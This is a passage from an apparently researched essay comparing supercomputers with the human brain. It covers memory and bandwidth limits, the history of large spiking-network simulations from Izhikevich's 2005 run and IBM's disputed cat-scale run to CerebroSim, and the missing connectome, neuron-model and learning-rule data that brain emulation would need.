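|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 terabytes | 1,000 terabytes |
| 4 | 400 terabytes | 4,000 terabytes |
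| 16 | 1,600 terabytes | 16,000 terabytes |

Only the smallest of these would have fitted in either machine. One byte is enough for a synaptic weight at the precision Carlsmith suggests, but it leaves no room to record where the connection leads. Identifying one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, or nearly five bytes. The simulation may also need to store how long a spike takes to arrive and some variables for learning, so 8 to 16 bytes per synapse is more realistic. At 8 bytes, 10^14 synapses need 800 terabytes, almost three times Jaguar's memory. At 16 bytes, 10^15 synapses need more than 50 times Jaguar's memory.

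A program can save memory by recomputing connections instead of storing them. Carlsmith reports that Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic weights, so Izhikevich regenerated the anatomy at every time step. That works if a formula produces the wiring, but a whole brain emulation has to reproduce the connections of one particular brain, and nobody knows a short formula for those.

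Supercomputer memory has since grown, though more slowly than arithmetic speed. The June 2025 Graph 500 list shows about 4,900 terabytes of memory on the nodes Fugaku used, enough to store 3×10^14 synapses at 16 bytes each. That is close to AI Impacts' upper estimate for the human brain.

### Memory bandwidth

Even if a machine could store all the synapses, it would still need enough memory bandwidth (the number of bytes its memory can deliver per second) to simulate them in real time. The simulation would read between 7×10^13 and 10^16 bytes per second, assuming AI Impacts' event rates and 4 to 16 bytes per event.

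Each of Jaguar's nodes could read about 25 gigabytes a second from main memory, or 4.8×10^14 bytes a second for the whole machine. That was more than six times the bandwidth needed at the low end and about a twentieth of what was needed at the high end. Tianhe-1A's main memory had about the same bandwidth as Jaguar's. Its graphics processors could read roughly another 10^15 bytes a second, but only from their own memory, which held less than a tenth of the machine's data.

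This calculation overstates Jaguar's capability, because memory delivers data in blocks, typically of 64 bytes. If every synapse sits in a different block, each event uses 64 bytes of bandwidth and Jaguar falls short by a factor of about 2.4 to 85. A programmer can avoid some of this extra traffic by storing all of one neuron's outgoing synapses together, so that a spike sets off a single long read. But the voltages of the receiving neurons are still scattered in memory, and the computer has to fetch and update them too.

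The shortfall in bandwidth is much smaller than in TEPS. In its Graph 500 run, Jaguar had about 15,000 bytes of memory bandwidth for every edge it traversed, so memory bandwidth cannot have been the limit. More likely causes are waiting for individual fetches, traffic between nodes and unoptimised code. The bandwidth calculation assumes perfect software and ignores the network, while the 2010 TEPS scores came from immature software, so the machines' real ability to move a brain's signals probably lay between the two estimates. Memory capacity is stronger evidence that the machines fell short, because better scheduling cannot make the data fit.

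### Bostrom's argument that speed would be the bottleneck

In 1998, Bostrom argued that anyone forecasting brain-scale hardware could focus on processor speed rather than memory. He wrote that computers had always had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and that a synapse probably needed only about one byte of storage. On his figures, a computer capable of 10^17 operations per second would have 10^17 bytes of memory, 200 times what 5×10^14 synapses required.

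The historical ratio of memory to speed did not last. Jaguar had about 0.17 bytes of memory for each FLOP/s of LINPACK speed, Tianhe-1A had about 0.1, and Fugaku has about 0.01. Bostrom's conclusion still held in 2010 by his own estimates, since Tianhe-1A had half the memory needed for a brain simulation but only about one fortieth of the speed.

Bostrom's conclusion depends on his firing rate of 100 signals a second. At a more realistic one per second, Tianhe-1A was already fast enough, but it had only half the memory needed at one byte per synapse, and a sixteenth at eight bytes. Memory then becomes the bottleneck, unless each synaptic event takes about 100 FLOPs or the program updates idle synapses at every step. Bostrom recognized that memory could also become the bottleneck if programs imitated groups of a thousand neurons very efficiently, as Moravec's estimate assumes, but he expected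 such programs to save memory as well.

Bostrom gave less attention to moving the data. He thought brain simulations would be relatively easy to divide among many processors, and suggested that a huge one might run on computers spread across the internet, though he set this aside in his forecast. A message between distant home computers takes tens of milliseconds, while a spike often reaches a neighbouring neuron in one or two. A simulation spread over the internet would therefore have to run much slower than a real brain, or keep closely connected neurons on the same computer.

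## What happened when supercomputers ran networks the size of a brain?

Benchmarks give only a rough idea of how fast a brain simulation would run, but several groups have run large simulations since 2005. Most of these are spiking networks, in which simplified neurons exchange spikes. Researchers usually report a simulation's speed as a slowdown factor, the number of seconds of computer time needed to simulate one second of brain activity, so a factor of 1 is real time.

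### One step of a simulation

A spiking simulation advances in steps of between a tenth of a millisecond and a millisecond. Before it starts, the program divides the neurons among the processors and usually stores each synapse alongside the neuron that receives its signals. Each step then has four parts:

1. **Update.** Every processor recalculates the voltages of its own neurons from the input they have received.
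2. **Collect.** It lists the neurons whose voltage has passed the threshold, which are the ones that spike.
3. **Exchange.** It sends this list to the other processors that hold targets of those neurons.
4. **Deliver.** The receiving processors look up the synapses belonging to each spike, fetch their weights and add them to the input of the target neurons. A spike takes time to travel along an axon, so the program often schedules the input for a later step.

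In *FAQs and Summary*, Modha (2007) calculated the computing resources needed to simulate a network about the size of a rat's cortex, with 55 million neurons and some 8,000 synapses per neuron. If each neuron fires once a second and the program updates it every millisecond, each simulated second requires 55 billion neuron updates and about 900 billion synapse updates. Each spike affects the neuron's outgoing synapses and, through the model's learning rule, its incoming ones too. The synapses also account for nearly all the memory and communication.

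IBM ran this network in 2007 on a Blue Gene/L with 32,768 processors and 8 terabytes of memory. Simulating one second took nine seconds for each hertz of average firing rate, where one hertz is one spike per neuron per second. The slowdown depends on the firing rate because the computer has to deliver more spikes when neurons fire more often.

Simulations lose time in all four parts except updating, since each processor works through its own neurons in order. The exchange is slow because the messages are small and go to many destinations. Processors also wait for one another. IBM's C2 simulator synchronised all of them at every step, so the others had to wait for the busiest one to finish. Delivery is slow because the synapses and target neurons are scattered in memory.

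Researchers differ on what slows these simulations most. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, name communication between nodes as the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons. Kunkel, Schmidt and colleagues (2014), in *Spiking network simulation code for petascale computers*, found that shrinking a program's records of synapses made it run the same network faster, although the calculations were identical. They took this as a sign that random memory access matters a great deal. Both can be right, because a program that communicates while doing other work will then be limited by memory.

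Delays in axons make it easier to hide the time processors spend exchanging spikes. In the benchmark that Kunkel and colleagues used, a spike takes 1.5 milliseconds to arrive and the simulation updates voltages in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so the processors need to exchange spikes only once every 15 steps.

### Izhikevich's 2005 run

The first of these runs to reach the human brain's neuron count used a cluster of only 27 processors running at 3 gigahertz. Eugene Izhikevich finished it in October 2005, simulating 100 billion neurons and almost 10^15 synapses. According to his account, quoted in the blog post *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, one second of activity took 50 days to simulate, or 4.3 million times longer than real time.

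Izhikevich's program regenerated the connections instead of storing them. A program can do this with a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. The program works out a neuron's targets when it needs them and then discards them. This is practical only if the synapses don't change. According to the account at acamedia.info, the run used the anatomy of a smaller, more detailed model but left out plasticity, the changes in synapses that underlie learning.

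Izhikevich's run can be used to estimate roughly how long a 2010 supercomputer would have taken. His 27 processors, at 3 gigahertz, would have completed about 3.5×10^17 cycles in the 50 days needed to simulate one second. Jaguar's 224,162 cores completed 5.8×10^14 cycles a second, so with the same work per cycle it would have needed about 600 seconds. Communication between thousands of times as many processors would probably have made it slower. On the other hand, some of the cycles in Izhikevich's run went into regenerating connections, and Jaguar's cores could do more arithmetic per cycle than many processors of 2005.

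### IBM's "cat-scale" simulation

IBM set its next record in November 2009 on Dawn, a Blue Gene/P at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Dawn had 147,456 processors, 144 terabytes of memory and a speed of 0.5 petaflop/s. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) reports a network of 1.617 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses that effectively filled the machine's memory. The simulation ran 643 times slower than real time per hertz of average firing rate. Two years later, Fischetti described it as a simulation of 4.5 percent of a human brain, although that figure refers to the cortex.

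Other accounts made the run sound faster. Berkeley Lab, which took part, called it near real-time. In *Archives for 2009*, Modha (2009) gives the slowdown as 100 to 1,000 times in one place and 83 times in another. The paper's figure is the most useful because it states how the slowdown depends on the firing rate. If the neurons fired five times a second, one simulated second would take nearly an hour.

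The model was more detailed than the rat-sized one. Its time step was 0.1 milliseconds instead of 1, its synapses reproduced four types of channel found in the cortex, and it included the thalamus, which relays signals to and from the cortex. Each neuron was still modeled as a single point with no dendrites.

The paper won the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for high-performance computing. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student on a competing project, was impressed that the workload varied by only 0.3 percent across the processors, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009). Uneven work leaves processors waiting at every step, but the work was divided so evenly that this had little to do with Dawn's slowness.

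### Markram's objection

Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project in Lausanne, attacked the announcement within days. His project had begun in 2005 as a partnership with IBM and aimed to simulate brain tissue in much greater biological detail. On 23 November he wrote to IBM's chief technology officer, Bernard Meyerson, and copied in reporters. In the letter, he called the work a scam and said it was "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity", according to eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*.

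Markram's scientific complaint was that IBM had used "point neurons", which he said lacked branches and detailed ion channels, among other things (Kurzweil Library, *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist*, 2009). Blue Brain's model neurons each had hundreds of electrical compartments.

Modha told interviewers that the simulation was cat-scale, meaning that it had as many neurons and synapses as a cat's cortex. He had not claimed to have built a cat's brain, and said before the announcement that the simulation was functionally less powerful than one. When asked in 2007 whether the earlier network was a rat brain, he answered "No." But "cat-scale" is easy to misunderstand, and headlines often dropped the word "scale."

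The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung thought the attack also weakened Markram's own position. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American, he argues that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and say the result is like a brain. Blue Brain had more realistic neurons, but it had no clear criterion for success and no connectome of the cortex to copy (a map of which neurons connect to which). It connected its neurons largely at random, wherever an axon and a dendrite happened to touch.

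The dispute matters to the comparison of supercomputers with brains mainly because it affects how much computation a brain simulation needs. On Carlsmith's figures, a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes about 90 times as much arithmetic as Izhikevich's simpler model, and dividing a neuron into hundreds of compartments multiplies the work again. The machines of 2010 simulated a small fraction of a human cortex hundreds of times too slowly, and they were even further from simulating a brain if Markram was right about the detail required.

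### IBM's estimates for a human cortex

In his 2007 post, Modha also estimated what a human-sized version would need. The human cortex has about 22 billion neurons, 400 times as many as the rat-sized model, so he multiplied the Blue Gene/L's 92 teraflop/s and 8 terabytes of memory by 400 to get 36.8 petaflop/s and 3.2 petabytes (3,200 terabytes). The processing speed is close to the 4×10^16 operations per second that Carlsmith reports as Modha's 2009 estimate.

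The rat-sized model ran nine times slower than real time at one hertz, and a machine 400 times larger would run a human-sized model just as slowly. By the same reasoning, simulating a human cortex in real time would take about 330 petaflop/s. Modha's estimate of about 2 petabytes a second for communication also looks too low, because 22 billion neurons each sending 8,000 66-byte messages a second would produce nearly 12 petabytes a second.

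The cat-scale run led IBM to a higher estimate. Modha's 2009 post says that a human-scale simulation in real time would probably need about 4 petabytes of memory and more than 1 exaflop/s. The post's own numbers roughly reproduce this:

0.5 petaflop/s ÷ 0.045 × 83 ≈ 920 petaflop/s

Using the paper's slowdown of 643 instead of 83 gives about 7 exaflop/s at one hertz. IBM expected a suitable machine in 2019, based on the trend in the TOP500 list. Frontier passed 1 exaflop/s on LINPACK about three years after that date.

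IBM's figure is the speed of a computer that could run the simulation, not the number of operations the simulation performs. In the rat-sized run, the Blue Gene/L could have done roughly 900 FLOPs in the time each synapse update took, and a simple update needs only a few. Most of that capacity must have gone unused or into other parts of the program. An estimate such as Carlsmith's, which counts the FLOPs a brain model performs, should therefore be much lower than IBM's, even if both describe the same model.

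### Sequoia and the K computer

In 2012, IBM simulated 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses on Sequoia, the supercomputer Kurzweil had cited in defence of his prediction. *10^14* (Wong, Preissl and colleagues, 2012) reports that the simulation used the machine's 1,572,864 cores and 1.5 petabytes of memory. It ran 1,542 times slower than real time, so half a second of activity took about 13 minutes to simulate.

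The network had six times as many neurons as a human brain but about 260 synapses per neuron, compared with thousands in a brain. It simulated TrueNorth, a chip design that IBM was developing for the US defence research agency DARPA, with connections between its parts based on data from macaque monkeys. Wong and colleagues say that it was not a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain. They chose its size to meet DARPA's target of 10^14 synapses.

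Modha (2012) reports a smaller version of the simulation, with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses. It ran 388 times slower than real time on a sixth as many processors as Sequoia had. The slowdown on Sequoia was four times as large, even though each processor handled only about a third more of the network.

The K computer's record run in 2013 was closer to an ordinary neuroscience simulation. It used NEST, an open-source program, and RIKEN's *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013) stresses that any scientist could use the same software. The network had 1.73 billion neurons and 10.4 trillion synapses, about 1 percent of the brain's network. One second of activity took 40 minutes to simulate, according to Medical Xpress' *K computer is unleashed for largest neuronal network simulation ever*. The simulation therefore ran 2,400 times slower than real time,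 taking about a quarter of a second for each 0.1-millisecond step.

Kunkel and colleagues later reported a slightly larger network on the same machine, with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses. It used 82,944 nodes with a total of 1.3 petabytes of memory. In 2009, IBM had fitted nearly as many synapses into a ninth of that memory, at 16 bytes per synapse, by giving its network a modular structure that could be described compactly. Kunkel's network ran in NEST, which allowed any neuron to connect to any other and needed about 100 bytes per synapse.

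Much of the extra memory went into finding the synapses. If a neuron has 10,000 targets scattered at random over the K computer's roughly 640,000 cores, it has no target on 98.4 percent of the cores and exactly one on about 1.5 percent. The older version of NEST stored each of these lone synapses in 48 bytes and added 136 bytes of structure meant for longer lists. Kunkel and colleagues reduced the synapse to 16 or 24 bytes and most of the structure to 24.

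Each core also stored a table of which neurons in the entire network connected to neurons on that core. The table took up about a third of a byte per neuron, or about 600 megabytes for 1.86 billion neurons, nearly a third of a core's share of the memory. For 86 billion neurons it would take up 28 gigabytes per core, so simulating a full human brain would have required a different data structure as well as a larger computer.

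Markus Diesmann, one of the project's leaders at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, reasoned that if a petaflop/s-class machine could represent 1 percent of the brain's network, exascale machines would be able to simulate all of it, neuron by neuron. He did not say that they would do so in real time.

| Run | Hardware | Neurons | Synapses | Memory | Slowdown factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
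| Izhikevich, 2005 | 27 processors | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | connections regenerated | 4.3 million |
| IBM, 2007 | Blue Gene/L, 32,768 processors | 55 million | 0.44 trillion | 8 terabytes | 9 per hertz |
| IBM, 2009 | Dawn, 147,456 processors | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | 144 terabytes | 643 per hertz |
| IBM, 2012 | Sequoia, 1,572,864 cores | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,500 terabytes | 1,542 |
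| NEST, 2013 | K computer | 1.7 billion | 10.4 trillion | about 1,300 terabytes | 2,400 |

The slowdown factors are hard to compare because the networks differ in size and firing rate. A fairer measure is the number of synaptic events each machine simulated per second of computer time. Dawn simulated 8.87 trillion ÷ 643, or about 14 billion. The K computer's benchmark network fired 4.5 times a second on average, which gives 10.4 trillion × 4.5 ÷ 2,400, or about 20 billion. The K computer was about 20 times faster than Dawn at arithmetic but simulated only about 40 percent more events. The Blue Gene/L of 2007 simulated more than either, at 49 billion, helped by a simpler model and a longer time step.

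These speeds support the Graph 500 results of 2010. AI Impacts' estimate of the brain's synaptic events per second is 1,300 to 46,000 times Dawn's rate. Intrepid, a machine of the same type running on a fifth of its nodes, fell short of the estimate for the brain by a factor of 2,500 to 90,000 in traversed edges per second (TEPS). The two measures come from different programs, so their rough agreement makes it less likely that immature benchmark software alone explains the low TEPS scores.

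### Larger and more detailed networks since 2024

Feng and colleagues describe the Digital Brain, a Chinese project published in 2024 that simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. It matched the human brain's neuron count but averaged only about 560 synapses per neuron. Golosio and colleagues note that it did not store information about individual synapses.

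The other simulation, published in 2025, modelled a mouse's whole cortex on Fugaku with detailed biophysical neurons, the kind of model Markram had favoured. It had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, and used 145,728 nodes, nearly the whole machine. Fugaku was about 40 times as fast as the K on LINPACK, but its network had about a two-hundredth as many neurons. That gives some idea of how much computing power biological detail requires, although the comparison ignores how fast each simulation ran.

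Some of the largest numbers in this field are projections. Golosio and colleagues write that their method could simulate 20 billion neurons, about as many as in a human cortex, and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, an exascale supercomputer at Jülich. Their largest actual simulations had about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses and ran on 1,024 graphics processors of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy.

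For larger configurations, four processors each built their share of a hypothetical bigger network. This shows whether the network would fit in memory and how long it would take to build, but not how fast it would run, because no spikes travel between the missing parts.

The same group also ran a model of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses, on 32 graphics processors. Although this network had less than a thousandth of a human brain's synapses, it ran about 15 times slower than real time.

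### CerebroSim in detail

CerebroSim, which Feng and colleagues ran on LineShine in 2026, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. That is a third to a half as many synapses as AI Impacts estimates the human brain has. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire units, among the simplest neuron models in use. Each one adds up its input, gradually loses the accumulated voltage and spikes if it reaches a threshold. The model used brain scans to set how many neurons each small region had and how likely regions were to connect, then drew the individual connections at random.

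The simulation used 18,432 of LineShine's nodes, each with a peak speed of 120.6 teraflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic:

18,432 × 120.6 teraflop/s ≈ 2.2 exaflop/s

It sustained 24.44 petaflop/s, about 1.1 percent of that peak. Earlier simulations of very different networks seem to have been similarly inefficient. The mouse cortex simulation ran at an estimated 7.31 petaflop/s, about 1.4 percent of Fugaku's full 64-bit peak of 537 petaflop/s.

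The percentage was low partly because the processes had to exchange spikes. The simulation ran as about 295,000 processes, and the average process sent spikes to 19,000 others, in messages that averaged only 357 bytes. Network links come close to full speed only with packets of several kilobytes. If that takes 8 kilobytes, messages of 357 bytes would use about 4.4 percent of a link's bandwidth.

CerebroSim avoids most of this loss by combining messages. Each process bundles messages that are going in the same general direction and passes them to an intermediate process, which sorts and forwards them. The program also takes advantage of the delays in axons, which average 76 time steps in this model. It sends urgent spikes first and sends the rest before they are due, while the processors are busy with other work. Compared with standard communication routines, these methods improved the performance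 of the whole application by 59 to 262 percent.

Once the messages arrive, memory is the main limit on delivery. Each node has 64 gigabytes of fast memory and 512 gigabytes of slower memory, and the program keeps the synapses and their index in the fast memory where it can. It also fetches the next synapse while processing the current one. But fetching further ahead made the program slower, because so few synapses are active at any moment that much of the extra data was useless.

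A second difficulty in delivery is that two threads (parts of a program running side by side) may change the same neuron at once. Programs often prevent this with locks, which make one thread wait. CerebroSim assigns each neuron to a single thread, so it needs no locks.

### Compressing and regenerating the synapses

The complete network needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. Those nodes have about 2.7 petabytes of memory in total, or at most 27 bytes per synapse, about a quarter of what NEST needed on the K computer.

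CerebroSim saves memory in two ways. The first is an index that lists only the neurons with targets on the local process, which addresses the same problem of mostly empty lists that Kunkel and colleagues faced. In a test on 144 nodes, the index reduced memory use to 65 percent of the original. The second is Izhikevich's method of regenerating synapses instead of storing them. When a neuron spikes, the program computes a seed from the neuron's identity and a few other values, and the seed produces the same targets, weights and delays every time. Together, the two methods reduced memory use to 21.8 percent of the original.

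Regeneration suits modern supercomputers because it uses extra calculation, which they can do easily, to save memory, which is scarce. Feng and colleagues adapted the matrix-multiplication circuits in LineShine's processors, which a spiking network would otherwise hardly use, to produce random numbers. They report that this had a negligible effect on the total running time.

But the method requires synapses that never change, so the network cannot learn. Feng and colleagues say they left out plasticity because there is too little biological evidence to model it reliably across the whole brain. With plasticity, the simulation would have to store at least the weights that had changed, so regeneration would save less memory as the network learned.

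### Scaling and real time

CerebroSim ran at a low percentage of peak speed but scaled well. With four times as many nodes for the same whole-brain network, it achieved 94 percent of the ideal speedup. A program can use only 1 percent of each node's arithmetic capacity and still run almost four times as fast on four times as many nodes.

The gains from adding nodes seem to have a limit, however. A network half the size kept 93 percent of the ideal speedup up to 9,216 nodes but only 71 percent at 18,432, because each node no longer had enough calculation to do while it exchanged data with the others. Dividing a network among more nodes to reach real time would run into the same problem, since each node would have less to calculate between exchanges.

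Feng and colleagues report computation times of around 2,900 seconds without stating how much brain activity they simulated, so the slowdown factor cannot be calculated. LineShine's peak speed of 2.7 exaflop/s and its memory of about 13 petabytes exceed both requirements that IBM set in 2009, but they do not establish that it can simulate a human brain in real time.

### Applying the 1.1 percent to Tianhe-1A

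CerebroSim's efficiency, 1.1 percent of peak speed, gives a rough idea of what Tianhe-1A, the fastest computer of 2010, might have achieved on a brain simulation. Tianhe-1A had a peak speed of 4.70 petaflop/s, so at that efficiency it would have reached about 52 teraflop/s (5.2×10^13 FLOP/s), one fiftieth of its LINPACK speed. That is above 10^13, the bottom of Carlsmith's range for the brain, but about half of Moravec's 10^14 and a twentieth of the 10^15 that Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not enough.

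Supercomputers running at the same 1.1 percent of peak would have passed each brain estimate later. Sustaining 10^15 FLOP/s would require a peak of about 9×10^16 FLOP/s. Roadrunner passed 10^15 FLOP/s on LINPACK in 2008, but the first machine on the TOP500 list with a peak above 9×10^16 FLOP/s was Sunway TaihuLight in 2016.

The percentage may be too low for Tianhe-1A. For each FLOP of peak speed, its main memory could deliver about one and a half times as many bytes as LineShine's fast memory can, or nearly five times as many counting the memory on its graphics processors. That should help a program that spends most of its time fetching synapses. FLOP/s also don't count much of a spiking simulation's useful work, such as looking up addresses and sorting messages, so the processors were not necessarily idle for the other 99 percent of the time.

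Other differences point the opposite way. CerebroSim benefited from sixteen more years of work on software, and its programmers designed it for LineShine's processors and network. CerebroSim also needed 4,608 nodes, and Tianhe-1A had less than a tenth of their memory, so it could not have held the simulated network in the same form, however slowly it ran.

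## What would a simulated mind have needed besides a fast computer?

If Tianhe-1A had had all the speed, memory and bandwidth a brain simulation could use, its programmers could have run a network of any size, but they could not have made it work like a human brain. Nobody knew which neurons connect to which, or how strongly. Nobody knew how much of a neuron's behaviour a model must reproduce, or what rules change the connections with experience. A simulated brain would also have needed a body, or a substitute for one.

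The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows how much these gaps matter even when computing power is plentiful. It has only 302 neurons, few enough to simulate on a home computer, and biologists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. Yet Carlsmith (2020) found no simulation that matched the worm's behaviour across different contexts. Lack of effort is part of the reason. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. But they mainly blame missing data, because the early worm projects began before anyone could record or stimulate enough of the worm's neurons to learn how they behave.

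### A wiring map

To map a connectome, researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from one slice to the next. The team that mapped the worm traced its neurons by hand, with coloured pens on printed images, and took 15 years. Their map combined parts of several worms and showed about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 electrical ones. In 2010 it was still the only complete connectome of any animal.

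Software now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of a female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, after 33 person-years of corrections. A map of a male's brain and nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) appeared in *Cell* in September 2026. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* says the whole map comes from a single fly. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* gives its size as more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports more than 300 million connections, probably because of a different counting rule.

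Maps of mammal brains are nowhere near complete:

| Animal | Neurons | Largest part mapped at the level of synapses | Share of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 302 | whole nervous system | 100% |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, corrections unfinished | nearly 100% |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | whole brain and nerve cord | 100% |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre of visual cortex | 0.2% |
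| Human | about 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre of temporal cortex | 0.00007% |

The mouse and human figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues and date from late 2025. Maps of human tissue are still limited to tiny portions, according to *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, a Brighter Side of News article on a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick. Even the map of the cubic millimetre is a draft, since people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

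The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than a larva's. Maximilian Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, argues in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that new techniques make it possible to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would cost some $120 billion. One technique swells the tissue to twenty times its normal size so that light microscopes can pick out the connections. Another gives each neuron its own colour, and software from Google speeds up the checking. Schons's figure is a forecast, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain at the level of synapses.

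### The strength and type of each connection

Electron microscopes show where synapses are but reveal little about the molecules in them. Those molecules determine whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving neuron, how strongly, and for how long. Modellers have to infer these properties from indirect evidence, such as the number of synapses that join two cells.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Randi and colleagues used light to activate individual neurons in the worm's head and recorded how the others responded. Across the 23,433 pairs of neurons they measured, signals often departed from the routes expected from the connectome because neurons also influence one another outside their synapses.

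Neuropeptides carry some of these signals, and Carlsmith left them out of his estimate. Simulating them may take little computation, but a model without them can still get the worm's behaviour wrong, and a faster computer would not fix that. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of it includes them.

Modellers can also adjust the unknown values until the simulated activity matches recordings from a real brain. But nobody has yet recorded every spike from even 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and 80 percent of a zebrafish larva's brain, but most are too slow to separate individual spikes. In mice, brain tissue scatters so much light that microscopes can follow single cells only in the outermost 1 to 1.5 millimetres.

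A model could match the recordings perfectly and still have the wrong values. The crab and lobster circuit discussed earlier produced similar rhythms with very different settings. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026) likewise point out in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* that a whole-brain model can reproduce large-scale activity without identifying a unique molecular cause. Researchers can narrow down the possibilities by stimulating or silencing particular neurons, but they can do this far more freely in a worm or a fly than in a person.

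### A neuron model that keeps what matters

Most of the worm's neurons seem to pass on signals of continuously varying strength instead of spiking. The simple spiking neurons that supercomputers simulate by the billion would therefore be the wrong model for them.

Simple spiking neurons have done much better in the fruit fly. Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a model of the fly's brain from the FlyWire connectome, with more than 127,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, as in CerebroSim. A connection's strength depends on how many synapses join the two cells. Whether the connection excites or inhibits depends on the transmitter that software predicted for the sending cell.

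Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, a scaling factor that applies to every synapse in the fly's brain. They used a known feeding circuit to set it, so that when the neurons that taste sugar fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron that helps extend the mouthpart fired at about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

The researchers then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on living flies. The model was right in 91 percent of 164 cases, which mainly concerned feeding and antenna grooming. It also pointed to a group of taste neurons that inhibit feeding.

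This is impressive for a model with one fitted number, but the tests covered circuits that biologists already knew well. The model's neurons are silent until something stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. The model also leaves out electrical synapses, treats dopamine as a simple excitatory signal, and has no body. Zanichelli and colleagues are not impartial about the model, since Philip Shiu is one of them. Their online summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, discloses that Shiu holds equity in Eon Systems, a brain-emulation company.

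A supercomputer of 2010 could easily have run the fly model, since IBM's rat-sized simulation of 2007 had nearly 9,000 times as many synapses as a fly's brain. Researchers could not build the model until 2024, when the connectome, a map of the fly's neurons and their connections, was finished.

### Could neuroscientists work out what matters?

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, two of the experts Carlsmith consulted, tested the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they studied the MOS 6502, a chip that powered the Apple I and early Atari game consoles, as if it were a brain. They knew how all 3,510 of its transistors were wired and could record every one at once in a simulation. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

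One of their experiments copied the way neuroscientists study brain damage. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Disabling any of a smaller group affected only one or two games. The transistors in this group do general work, such as part of an addition, that one game uses at that point and another does not. A researcher who saw the same pattern in a brain might wrongly conclude that some of the cells were specialised for *Donkey Kong*.

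Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors whose activity followed the screen's brightness, and for patterns in the combined activity of whole areas of the chip. They found plenty of structure, some of it similar to what neuroscientists report from brains, but it did not show how the chip runs a program. The comparison is imperfect, because brains have more redundancy than chips and neuroscientists developed their methods for brains. Still, Jonas and Kording had far better data than anyone has for a living animal, so better data alone may not be enough to explain a brain.

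However, researchers can sometimes copy a system without being able to explain it. The simulated chip ran the games correctly because it had the right wiring and a reliable rule for how a transistor behaves. A brain simulation might likewise succeed without anyone understanding how the brain thinks. But researchers lack an equally reliable rule for how a neuron behaves, and without one they would need some understanding of the brain to decide which biological details they can safely omit.

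### Rules for learning

A connectome records the brain at the moment of death. It may contain traces of what the animal learned, but it does not contain the rules for how its synapses would have kept changing. A simulated person with fixed synapses could perhaps follow a short conversation, since ongoing neural activity can hold some information for a few seconds, but would probably form no lasting memories.

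Izhikevich's simulation, CerebroSim and the fly model all have fixed synapses. IBM's rat-sized network used a general learning rule that nobody had fitted to a particular brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial data on plasticity in zebrafish larvae, and in every animal they surveyed, the longest recordings of brain activity cover less than a hundredth of the animal's lifespan. An inaccurate rule could do more harm than no rule, because small errors in each update could accumulate over simulated days and ruin a good copy.

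The criteria for a "minimal brain emulation" require a model to include nearly all the neurons, their actual connections and different cell types, and to run at the timescale of spikes. They don't require learning, so a model could meet them and still be unable to remember anything new.

### A body and its senses

An animal's movements change what it senses, and its senses guide the next movement. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, simulated a worm's neurons, muscles and body in considerable detail, but signals travelled only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm could crawl but could not feel or smell its surroundings.

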